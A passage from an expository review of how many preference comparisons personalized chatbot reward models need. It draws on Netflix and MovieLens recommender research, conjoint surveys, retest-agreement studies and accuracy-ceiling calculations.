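If a person gives three films two stars each, the system can lower all its predictions for that person, even if the films have nothing in common. This adjustment requires estimating only one number, so it takes few ratings.

Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, gives the formula that one of the winning team's models used to estimate a person's leniency. It adds up how far the person's ratings lie above or below what each film usually gets, then divides by n + 10, where n is the number of ratings. If five ratings average 0.6 stars below what the films usually get, the estimated leniency is −3/15 = −0.2 stars. The person's own data get a share of n/(n + 10), the same form as the n/(n + k) in the theory of comparisons. Ten ratings give a share of one half, which took 24 to 96 comparisons in the earlier examples with six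 personal weights.

How leniently each person rates and each film's average rating explain much of what Netflix could predict about people's ratings. The table shows the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) in stars.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Leniency and film averages, both changing over time | 0.9605 |
| The same, with each person's use of the scale | 0.9555 |
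| Cinematch, Netflix's own recommender | 0.9514 |
| The second model, with the number of ratings the person gave that day | 0.9278 |
| Target for the prize, 10% below Cinematch | 0.856 |

The second model does not model taste, but its error was within half a percent of Cinematch's, and the fourth model beat Cinematch. The fourth model's error was only 8% above the level that won the prize, although the winning entry blended many models of taste. Some of the remaining error comes from inconsistency in people's ratings, which no model can remove.

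None of this helps to predict a comparison. If Joe usually rates films 0.3 stars below average, both predicted ratings in a pair fall by 0.3 stars, and the difference between them stays the same. The effect of a bad mood also cancels out if Joe judges both films in the same session. Koren's adjustment for each person's use of the scale multiplies the film effects, so it can widen or narrow the predicted gap but normally leaves the same film ahead.

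A recommender can also appear to have learned a person's tastes when it has only learned how leniently they rate. With 13 to 19 ratings, ItemItem predicted better than the film average but worse than the film average adjusted for leniency. Bell and Koren avoid this confusion in *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering* by removing such "global effects" from the ratings before they look for similar films or people.

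A fairer comparison with chatbots therefore uses the order in which a system ranks films. Leniency never changes that order, so the two averages in Kluver and Konstan's study rank films identically. Funk SVD needed two ratings before its top 20 recommendations were better than the baseline's, and four to do well on both accuracy and ranking. Four ratings put four films in order, which gives at most 4.6 bits, the same maximum as for four PRISM answers. Four film ratings therefore provide at most as much information about taste as about five ideal comparisons. That is still close to the estimate for chatbots, but Funk SVD also used film features learned from hundreds of ratings per film.

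### Which films to ask about

Rating films takes time, and some users leave before they finish. In 2012, Cremonesi, Garzotto and Turrin still described the number of ratings to collect from a new user as unresolved. The choice of films turned out to matter as much as the number of ratings.

Rashid, Albert and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to Know You*, first considered asking about the films with the highest entropy, those with the most evenly spread ratings, because these ratings should in theory carry the most information. But a film with only two ratings, a one and a five, also has high entropy, and hardly anyone has seen it. Two people in a pilot test each had to look through several hundred titles before finding ten they could rate.

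The researchers then tried other rules on people joining MovieLens. The site showed each new user pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten.

| How the site chose films | Average pages needed | People who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular first | 1.9 | 10 of 91 |
| Similar to films already rated | 2.3 | 10 of 92 |
| Entropy times the logarithm of popularity | 4.0 | 13 of 92 |
| The site's old method, mostly random | 7.0 | 16 of 76 |

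People who declined to join the experiment got the old method, so the last row isn't a strict comparison. The first three rows show that a rule can greatly reduce the effort of signing up just by selecting films that people have seen.

Rashid and colleagues simulated the sign-up process with 7,335 past users who had each rated at least 200 films. Choosing titles by entropy times popularity gave the most accurate predictions for a given number of titles shown, with popularity alone close behind. Choosing films similar to those already rated produced by far the most ratings, but predictions from 57 of these ratings were only about as accurate as those from eight ratings of random films. Someone who has rated one *Star Trek* film has usually seen the others and likes them too, so most of the system's questions only confirm one taste.

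### Interviews that branch

The patent *Bootstrapping recommender system and method* (Koren, Lempel and Golbandi, 2013) describes a later method, an interview that uses a decision tree to choose each question based on the user's earlier answers. In its example, the first question is about *The Royal Tenenbaums*. Users can reply that they like it, dislike it or don't know it, and those who like it get a question about *Armageddon* next.

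Each point in the tree stands for the past users who gave the same replies so far. The system predicts a new user's rating of any film from that group's average rating for the film. To build the tree, it tries every film as the next question and keeps the one whose three resulting groups have the smallest squared error across all films. Koren and colleagues suggest stopping after six or seven questions, because further questions add little accuracy.

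The tree's gains level off that early partly because most replies are "don't know". Sun, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Multiple-Question Decision Trees for Cold-Start Recommendation*, report that more than 80% of users give that reply at each question. At 80%, if the replies were independent, a user would recognize an average of 1.4 films in seven questions, and about one user in five would recognize none.

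The few users who do know the films are soon split into very small groups. Suppose 10% of people like each film, 10% dislike it and the replies are independent. Of the roughly 90,000 Netflix users in Sun and colleagues' training data, only about nine would share any particular sequence of four likes and dislikes, which is too few to predict ratings of thousands of films. A model with personal weights doesn't have this problem, because it adds up evidence from every answer instead of dividing people into ever smaller groups.

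Both teams tried asking several questions at a time. Koren and colleagues ran five trees side by side and averaged their predictions, giving more weight to trees in which the user recognized films. Their formula counts a like five times as much as a dislike and 250 times as much as a "don't know". On one dataset, using five trees lowered the error by 0.7%, from 0.9725 to 0.9656, but required five times as many questions. With 30 trees the error was 0.9622, and adding more barely changed it.

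Sun and colleagues instead put up to four questions at each point in a single tree and predicted ratings with a regression on all the user's replies so far. Their trees kept improving after the single-question trees had stopped. In a test with 76 people, a screen with one like-or-dislike question took 4.4 seconds and a screen with four took 10.4 seconds, so grouping cut the time per question by about 40%. Reading and comparing two chatbot answers of 100 words each takes most of a minute.

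### People who resemble few others

Recommender researchers use the term "grey sheep" for people whose ratings don't consistently agree with those of any group. UserUser predicts their ratings poorly because it relies on finding similar people. More ratings from a grey sheep don't solve this, since they only make it clearer that nobody similar is in the data.

The branching interview shows in detail how such people lose out. To avoid relying on small groups, Koren and colleagues pull each group's average toward that of the larger group it came from:

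predicted rating = (n × group average + 200 × prediction for the larger group) / (n + 200)

where n is the number of people in the group who rated the film. If 1,800 people gave the same replies as the new user and rated the film, their average counts for 90% of the prediction. If only 50 did, it counts for 20%, and the prediction comes mostly from people who answered differently. The rule lowers the error for users as a whole, and unusual users pay for it with predictions that suit somebody else.

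Matrix factorization works better for grey sheep because it doesn't require another user with similar tastes. A user who likes both slapstick and slow historical dramas can have high weights for both, even if no other user does, as long as enough people like each kind of film for the system to learn both features. A preference model with shared features has the same advantage.

Koren and colleagues also found that the predictions with the lowest error lead to dull recommendations, because they favor films that nearly everyone likes. They instead rank films by the predicted rating minus 0.8 times the film's overall average, which favors films that the user's group likes much more than other people do. A developer could rank a chatbot's candidate answers in a similar way, though people may mind a strange answer more than a strange film suggestion.

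### Conjoint analysis

Market researchers use choice-based conjoint analysis to learn people's tastes from their choices between made-up products. Each product combines levels of a few attributes, such as brand, package and price. The researchers vary the combinations between questions and estimate a value for each level, using the same kind of model that links scores to choices between chatbot answers.

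Johnson and Orme (1996), in *How Many Questions Should You Ask In Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, give an example with three levels of each attribute. Brand A is worth 0.5 and brand B −0.3, while the best price is worth 0.9 and the middle one 0.1. If the package is the same, brand A at the middle price therefore scores the same as brand B at the best price. A choice between these two would be close to 50/50 and would show how a person weighs brand against price. The values within each attribute add up to zero, so three attributes with three levels each need only six weights, as in the earlier examples.

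Johnson and Orme reanalyzed 21 commercial studies, which covered products from beverages to airplanes. People answered between 8 and 20 questions each, for a total of about 100,000. Even with 20, the researchers say, such studies seldom provide enough data to estimate one person's values, so analysts usually pooled everyone's choices. The n/(n + k) formula gives a sense of why. With k = 24, as in the earlier example with six weights, a person's own data deserve the following share:

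| Questions per person | Share for personal data |
|---|---|
| 8 | 25% |
| 12 | 33% |
| 20 | 45% |
| 30 | 56% |

Conjoint questions often include more than two products, so each answer reveals somewhat more than a choice between two would. But in a short survey, a separate estimate for each person would still be mostly noise.

Market researchers later solved this with hierarchical Bayes, which estimates individuals and the population together. It assumes that people's weights follow a normal distribution around an average, then repeats two steps thousands of times:

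1. Using the current average and spread, draw a plausible set of weights for each person that takes their choices into account.
2. Using everyone's weights, draw a new average and spread.

The method estimates a person's weights by averaging their draws. In effect, it finds k from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to guess it. It also learns which tastes go together, so a choice that shows a person cares about price can change the estimate of how much they value a brand. The method that Puech and colleagues tested on simulated students also learned an average and a spread.

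### What happens as people answer more questions

Most of the 21 data sets had no held-out choices, so Johnson and Orme couldn't measure how accurately the weights predicted new choices. Instead, they measured reliability by splitting the respondents into two random halves, estimating average weights from each half and squaring the correlation between the two sets of weights. They defined error as one minus the squared correlation.

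Doubling the number of questions per person reduced the error by about 30%. Johnson and Orme conclude that this is about as effective as doubling the number of people, reasoning that precision improves with the square root of the sample size. That seems to overstate the value of extra questions, because the square-root rule applies to standard errors, while one minus a squared correlation behaves like a variance. Doubling the number of people should therefore cut it by about half in most of these studies, and by about a third in the noisiest. Extra questions probably help less because they don't reduce the error due to differences between people, as in the bound that Barreto and colleagues proved. However, only more answers from a given person can directly improve the estimate of that person's weights.

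The same data show little sign of fatigue. In the larger studies, later answers were slightly more reliable than earlier ones, and people answered faster as they went, taking about 35 seconds for the first question and 12 for each of the last few. Twenty questions took about five minutes. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* extended the test to 30 questions with online participants and found only limited signs of careless answering.

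But people's priorities changed during the survey. In seven of the larger studies, brand was 1.9 times as important as price on the first question, but equally important by the tenth. Johnson and Orme suggest that people rely on brand as a shortcut at first and become better shoppers with practice. The shift was much smaller among people who had already completed another conjoint exercise.

This matters for personalized chatbots because their estimated break-even number depends entirely on a person's first few comparisons. If people initially judge answers by a conspicuous feature such as length, and pay more attention to content later, the first four comparisons will predict the next 40 poorly. Developers could check for this by fitting separate weights to early and late comparisons. Which weights to use would depend on how people use the chatbot. Johnson and Orme think early answers may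 better reflect impulse purchases and later ones more considered purchases.

Six of the studies also asked people for their second choice among the products on the screen. Second choices took only 14% as long as first choices, but the weights estimated from them were less extreme and undervalued the best level of an attribute in 30 of 34 cases. The bias didn't appear when Johnson and Orme simulated the choices on a computer, so they attribute it to psychology and recommend asking only for first choices.

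PRISM comparisons raise a similar concern. Four ratings make six pairs, three that include the person's favorite answer and three that don't. If people judge the answers they like less differently from their favorites, the pairs without the favorite may mislead a model about what they want most. The bias may be weaker in PRISM because participants rated each answer on a slider instead of choosing twice.

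Conjoint surveys also usually let people reject every product, and respondents did so 21% of the time. Where the data showed a pattern, they rejected everything because the products were unattractive, not to avoid a difficult choice. A comparison between two chatbot answers has no such option, so it can't show that both are bad. Adding that option would recover some of the information about absolute quality that a star rating provides.

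### Fixed lists and new answers

Chatbot developers can reuse the statistical methods almost unchanged, including fitting a few weights per person and pulling them toward an average, but they lack a fixed list of items. The average Netflix user had rated only about 1% of the films, but because all users rated films from the same list of 17,770, the system could estimate what each film was like from its ratings. Chatbot users write their own prompts and get newly written answers, so two people almost never judge the same pair.

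Every chatbot answer is therefore like a newly released film. Pilászy and Tikk (2009) studied how to predict ratings of new films from metadata, the descriptive information about a film. They looked for a linear map from the metadata to the numbers that matrix factorization would have learned from ratings, much as LoRe does with a reward model's output. In their study, just ten people's ratings of a new film predicted other people's ratings better than all its metadata did. A chatbot answer never collects ten ratings before the system has to score it. A language model captures much more about a text than metadata captures about a film, but the result still suggests that poor features may limit a personalized model more than having too few comparisons from the new person.

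If chatbot developers gave every user the same fixed questionnaire, their system could find similar people directly, as UserUser does. The system would still need features computed from text to predict choices on prompts outside the questionnaire. Even with this kind of overlap in what people judged, Peng and colleagues gained only one point on app screens.

Chatbots have one advantage over film recommenders, because people can judge any two answers as soon as they have read them. Nobody replies "don't know", so a developer can choose the most informative pairs without worrying about whether the user has seen them before. Pure entropy was useless for choosing films on MovieLens because users often hadn't seen the ones it picked.

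Conjoint analysis handles new items better than collaborative filtering does, because a new product is still a combination of known attribute levels. The questionnaire method of Thonet and colleagues works much like a conjoint study, since it also fits a weight for each named feature. But market researchers study one type of product at a time and choose a few attributes they already know matter, while a chatbot user may want a short answer about a recipe and a long one about a lease. In the example with six weights, 20 comparisons give personal data a share of 45%. If those comparisons are split evenly across four kinds of request in which the person's tastes are unrelated, each kind gets only five comparisons and a share of 17%.

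## Why accuracy stops rising

If a personalized model stops improving after 50 comparisons, collecting 50 more may waste the person's time. The person may be too inconsistent for any model to predict better, or may share so many tastes with everyone else that there is little left to learn. The model's features may also fail to capture what the person cares about, or its encoder may be unable to use a long history. Or the person's tastes may differ between topics or change over time, so that old comparisons predict new choices poorly.

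### How often people repeat a choice

Retest agreement is how often a person makes the same choice when shown the same pair again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains one of the few measurements of it for chatbot answers. In the main study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model wrote both answers, but it had access to facts about the person for only one of them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

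| First preference | Same side again | Retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Flipping a coin would give 50%. With only 75 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 79%, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the choices come from ten people. The definition of agreement may also make people look less consistent than they are. Participants could call a pair a tie, as they did for 18% of pairs in the main study, and preferring one answer at first but later calling the pair a tie counts as disagreement. If one repeat in ten was a tie, and half of those would have matched the first choice had ties not been allowed, agreement would be 73%.

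Probably few participants repeated a choice just because they remembered it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants reported only 9% of 200 such swaps. Some may have noticed a swap without reporting it, since 40% of participants showed signs of awareness during the study or afterward.

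### From retest agreement to a ceiling

Suppose a person picks their favored answer with the same probability q in every pair, and their first and second choices are independent. They repeat a choice by picking the favored answer twice or the other answer twice, so retest agreement A is

A = q² + (1 − q)²

The best possible model always predicts the favored answer and is right with probability q. Solving for q gives

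ceiling = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With A = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and the ceiling is 80%.

At the other extreme, the person is certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, so they repeat every certain choice and half of the random ones. If they repeat 68% of their choices overall, they are certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. The best model predicts all of the certain choices and half of the random ones, which is also 68%, so the ceiling on accuracy equals the agreement rate, A.

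Every other mixture gives a ceiling between these two. If the score gaps follow a normal distribution and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, 68% agreement implies a ceiling of about 76%.

| Retest agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 59% (slight preferences) | 59% | 71% |
| 68% (all pairs) | 68% | 80% |
| 74% (strong preferences) | 74% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
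| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Sampling error widens the range further. Agreement between 57% and 79% is compatible with any ceiling from 57% to 88%.

The formula also assumes that people don't change their minds between the two sessions. If they do, agreement falls and the estimated ceiling is too low for choices made at one time. The estimate is too high if people remember their first choice or always click the answer on the left. Swapping the positions of the two answers in the second session reveals the habit of always clicking on one side.

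The accuracy ceiling can be higher than retest agreement, though researchers sometimes treat the two as equal. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement. That agreement is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 73.9% to 85%, and if the ceiling is 85%, the model could still gain 12 points.

Inconsistency in the test data lowers measured accuracy more than inconsistency in a large training set. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels used to train a reward model on pooled comparisons, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. Flipping 10% of the test labels would lower a model's measured accuracy from 70% to 66%, regardless of how much data it was trained on. The comparisons used to adapt the model to a new person are too few for errors to cancel, so inconsistency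 also makes accuracy rise more slowly at first.

### Larger retest studies

In the largest retest study in this literature, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, rather than to compare chatbot answers. They analyzed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six pairs came up twice in every session.

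On average, people departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The best model would predict the usual choice, so its accuracy would be at most about 80% to 94%, whatever the mix of certain and uncertain pairs. This estimate is slightly too high because even someone who chooses by flipping a coin six to ten times will appear to have a usual choice and will match it 62% to 66% of the time.

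If everyone picks their usual side 80% of the time, they give the same answer on a retest 68% of the time, the same rate as in the memory study. The match may be a coincidence, since the kidney study described each patient by eight facts and its choices carried more moral weight.

People changed their choices most on pairs with many trade-offs, and on pairs whose two patients scored almost equally under the person's own fitted weights. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier kidney study with fewer than 50 participants, also found that people changed their choices more on difficult pairs. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports that participants in that earlier study departed from their usual choice 10% to 18% of the time on certain pairs. So answers are noisier on some pairs than on others, and the 80% ceiling for chatbot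 answers in the memory study is probably too high.

PRISM-X has more people and real chatbot conversations, but no delay between the two judgments it compares. Kirk and colleagues had participants both rate and rank the four conversations in each trial. The ratings and the ranking put the same conversation first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Their average Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.57. Leaving ties aside, the two methods ordered 78.5% of pairs the same way. If that figure were retest agreement, the ceiling would be between 78.5% and 88%. But it measures agreement between two ways of asking within one sitting, and agreement after several days would probably be lower.

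The original PRISM data also include some accidental retests, because participants sometimes typed the same prompt again and got the same answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined 44 cases in which someone scored the identical answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 cases the content offered no basis for a preference. In another 14, a person could reasonably judge the answer in more than one way. For example, a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model could seem balanced or evasive. The researchers selected only inconsistent cases, so these can't be used to estimate how often people score the same answer consistently.

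These studies do not establish the accuracy ceiling for PRISM, where the best models reach about 65%. If the ceiling is 68%, inconsistency explains almost all of the plateau, but if it is 88%, models could still gain 23 points.

### The magic barrier in film ratings

Recommender researchers measured this problem earlier and with more data. Hill, Stead and colleagues had 22 people rate the same films twice, six weeks apart (*Recommending and Evaluating Choices in a Virtual Community of Use*, 1995). The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83. If the errors in the two sets are independent, even perfect predictions of people's lasting opinions would correlate with one set at only √0.83, or about 0.91.

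Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, asked 118 people to rate 100 films on three occasions. The root-mean-square difference between two of a person's ratings of the same film was 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on how the sessions were compared. Both ratings contain errors, so the error in one rating is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

That error is the lowest any recommender could reach on such ratings, a limit that Alejandro Bellogín, Alan Said and others call the magic barrier. If Netflix users were as inconsistent as Amatriain's participants, their inconsistency accounted for between 21% and 45% of the squared error at the Netflix Prize target of 0.856 stars, and better models could still have reduced the rest.

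The barrier also differs between people. Bellogín, Said and de Vries (2014), in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, measured how coherently each person rated films with similar features. Recommenders made smaller errors for people whose ratings were more coherent. A developer could use a measure like this to identify inconsistent people without asking anyone to rate a film twice, but might wrongly include people with complicated tastes.

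Star ratings somewhat overstate how inconsistent comparisons are, because mood cancels out when a person compares two films. But they show why close pairs are difficult. If rating errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.39 to 0.58 stars, a person's ratings put two films in the right order 89% to 96% of the time when their true ratings are one star apart, and 73% to 82% of the time when they are half a star apart.

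### Room for personalization

Even when the ceiling is high, personalization can add little if the population baseline is already close to it. The table estimates this gap, the room for personalization, using measures of disagreement from Dong and colleagues. Its last column is 100% minus the accuracy of always predicting the majority's choice, which is the most that knowledge of personal taste could add.

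| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs with at least 30% against the majority | Consistency | Most that personal taste could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | Perfect | 41 to 49 points |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | Not measured | 13 to 19 points |

Separate models for each rater reach 80% accuracy on P-SOUPS. Its raters are perfectly consistent, so a better model could in principle gain all of the remaining 20 points. On TL;DR, any inconsistency in a labeler's choices lowers the highest accuracy a model can reach. If that ceiling is 90%, models can improve by only 3 to 9 points. Dong and colleagues found the largest gains from personalization on P-SOUPS, while nearly all methods performed about equally on TL;DR.

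A baseline can fall short of the ceiling because people differ, but also because it has not fully learned what the average person likes. TL;DR labelers agreed with each other about 72% of the time, so the best single prediction for everyone must be right at least that often. For example, if people split 80 to 20 on a pair, two of them agree 68% of the time, but always predicting the majority's choice is right 80% of the time. Yet the baseline that Cai and colleagues trained scored about 68%, and their best personalized model about 70%. If the 72% holds for their test pairs, both models scored below what a model could reach without any personal information.

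Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found a similar pattern in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, which reanalyzed the ratings of 1,396 PRISM participants. Replacing the pooled model with a stronger one raised accuracy on held-out choices by 1.11 points, while the largest gain from personal information was 0.13 points. People differed in stable ways, especially in how much length mattered to them, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate these differences well. At this stage, a developer would gain more from improving the shared model than from adding a personal one.

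### Features that leave something out

In the earlier example, the model's one feature captured half of the variance between people, so the model could never remove more than half of the squared error. If the baseline is at chance and the gaps are not too large, the gain in accuracy is at most √0.5, or 71%, of the gain with complete features.

Features computed from text can easily miss the form of an answer. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to judge how similar 90 pairs of chatbot answers were in meaning and in form. They compared these judgments with the similarity of the answers' embeddings, the numbers a language model computes to represent a text. The correlation was 0.42 for meaning but only 0.14 for form, too weak to distinguish from chance. Checking whether both answers used lists gave a correlation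 of 0.59 with the judgments of form.

Embeddings may still contain the information. A single similarity score averages over thousands of numbers, and a trained model might find the few that reflect lists or headings. But a method that compares new answers with past choices by overall similarity, as some methods in the section on adaptation do, could miss them.

The form of an answer matters to people even when nobody asks them about it. The PRISM survey did not cover length, formatting or refusals, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that these were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text measures of the qualities it did cover. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is about the use of personal facts, yet the two features with the largest weights were the difference in the number of headings and the relative length of the answers.

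If an encoder is trained only on short histories, accuracy can plateau even when its features capture everything the person cares about. This plateau can look the same as one caused by missing features.

### Tastes that depend on the topic

If a person's tastes differ between topics but the model learns a single set of weights for them, those weights can only be a compromise across topics. More comparisons make the estimate of that compromise more precise, but they don't let the model represent the differences between topics.

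Suppose half of the variance in people's tastes applies to every topic, and the other half is specific to each topic and unrelated to the rest. The table shows how much of the squared error on a new topic the model could remove if it were given the person's exact tastes on other topics.

| Other topics known exactly | Squared error removed on a new topic |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 40% |
| Unlimited | 50% |

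A model trained on one topic can't separate a person's general taste from their taste in that topic. Spreading 40 comparisons over four topics may therefore help it predict preferences on a fifth better than 40 comparisons on one topic would, even though it learns less about each. Only comparisons on the new topic can take the model past 50%.

Some tastes do carry over from one conversation to another. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that PRISM participants who asked in written comments for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation. Participants' stated general priorities, such as helpfulness, did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

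### Tastes that change

As a person's tastes change, their old comparisons become less useful, so the amount of useful data stops growing. If only a person's last 50 comparisons still reflect their taste and k is 24, about a third of the squared error remains no matter how long the person uses the chatbot.

Keswani and colleagues tried to distinguish changed tastes from inconsistent answers. They fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and measured how often the models for successive sessions made the same predictions. They then divided people at the median on this measure and, separately, on how consistently each person answered the repeated pairs.

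Most people were either stable on both scales (147 people) or unstable on both (153). Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. In the unstable group, the error rate also rose with the number of questions since training, and this rise was clear for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. People in the stable group came to rely more on the feature they considered most important.

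The evidence that people's tastes really change is weaker than these results suggest. A model fitted to 60 inconsistent choices will differ from one fitted to another 60, even if the person's taste stays the same. That alone could explain why so many people were unstable on both scales. The models also agreed less when the sessions were further apart. This is better evidence of change, because inconsistency alone wouldn't cause it, but the correlation was only −0.12.

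Over longer periods, people's descriptions of their tastes seem steady. When Kirk and colleagues showed returning PRISM participants what they had written two years earlier about how a chatbot should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. When given the option, 47% edited it, and most edits were small. But general statements are a poor guide to the features people reward, so their choices may have changed more than their descriptions.

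### Telling the causes apart

A developer can test for each cause by changing one thing and keeping the rest of the experiment the same.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few comparisons | Collect more from the same people | Accuracy starts rising again |
| Inconsistent choices | Repeat questions within a session | People often contradict themselves within minutes |
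| Little disagreement | Have more raters judge the same pairs | Two people agree about as often as one person does with themselves |
| Missing features | Add features and refit on the same comparisons | Accuracy rises without new data |
| Limited encoder | Fit personal weights to the same comparisons instead | The fitted model keeps improving |
| Tastes that vary by topic | Adapt on one topic, then test on it and on new topics | Accuracy is lower on the new topics, relative to the baseline |
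| Tastes that change | Repeat questions after minutes, days and months | Agreement falls as the delay grows |

The first test needs a lot of data, because a slow rise is easy to mistake for a plateau. In the earlier example with six features and modest differences between people, k is 96. If the baseline is at chance, going from 50 to 100 comparisons raises accuracy from about 56% to 57%. An experiment with a two-point margin of error could not reliably distinguish that increase from a plateau.

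The test for disagreement has a convenient formula. On a given pair, let q be each person's probability of choosing the first answer. Averaged over pairs,

agreement with oneself − agreement between people = 2 × variance of q between people

If people agree with themselves 68% of the time and with each other 60% of the time, a person's probability of choosing a given option typically differs from the average by 20 percentage points (a variance of 0.04). A personalized model can learn these differences. If both figures are 68%, there are no such differences to learn, even though the baseline is wrong on many choices.

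Inconsistency and missing features are the hardest causes to separate, since both produce errors that the model can't predict. Suppose a model is right on 65% of held-out choices and people pick their favored answer 80% of the time on every pair. The share of pairs on which the model has identified the favored answer is

(0.65 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 75%

so the model is still wrong about the person's real preference on a quarter of the pairs. To check this, a developer can ask each test question three times and score the model against the majority of the answers. That majority matches the favored answer 90% of the time, and the model's measured accuracy should rise to about 70%. The errors that remain on pairs where someone gave the same answer all three times are the best place to find missing features. If most of those pairs differ in headings or tone, the developer knows what to add.

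Repeated questions take little of each person's time when a developer spreads them over many people. If 1,000 people each repeat five pairs, at half a minute per comparison, each person spends two and a half extra minutes. The resulting 5,000 repeats give a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with more than 5 points in the memory study.
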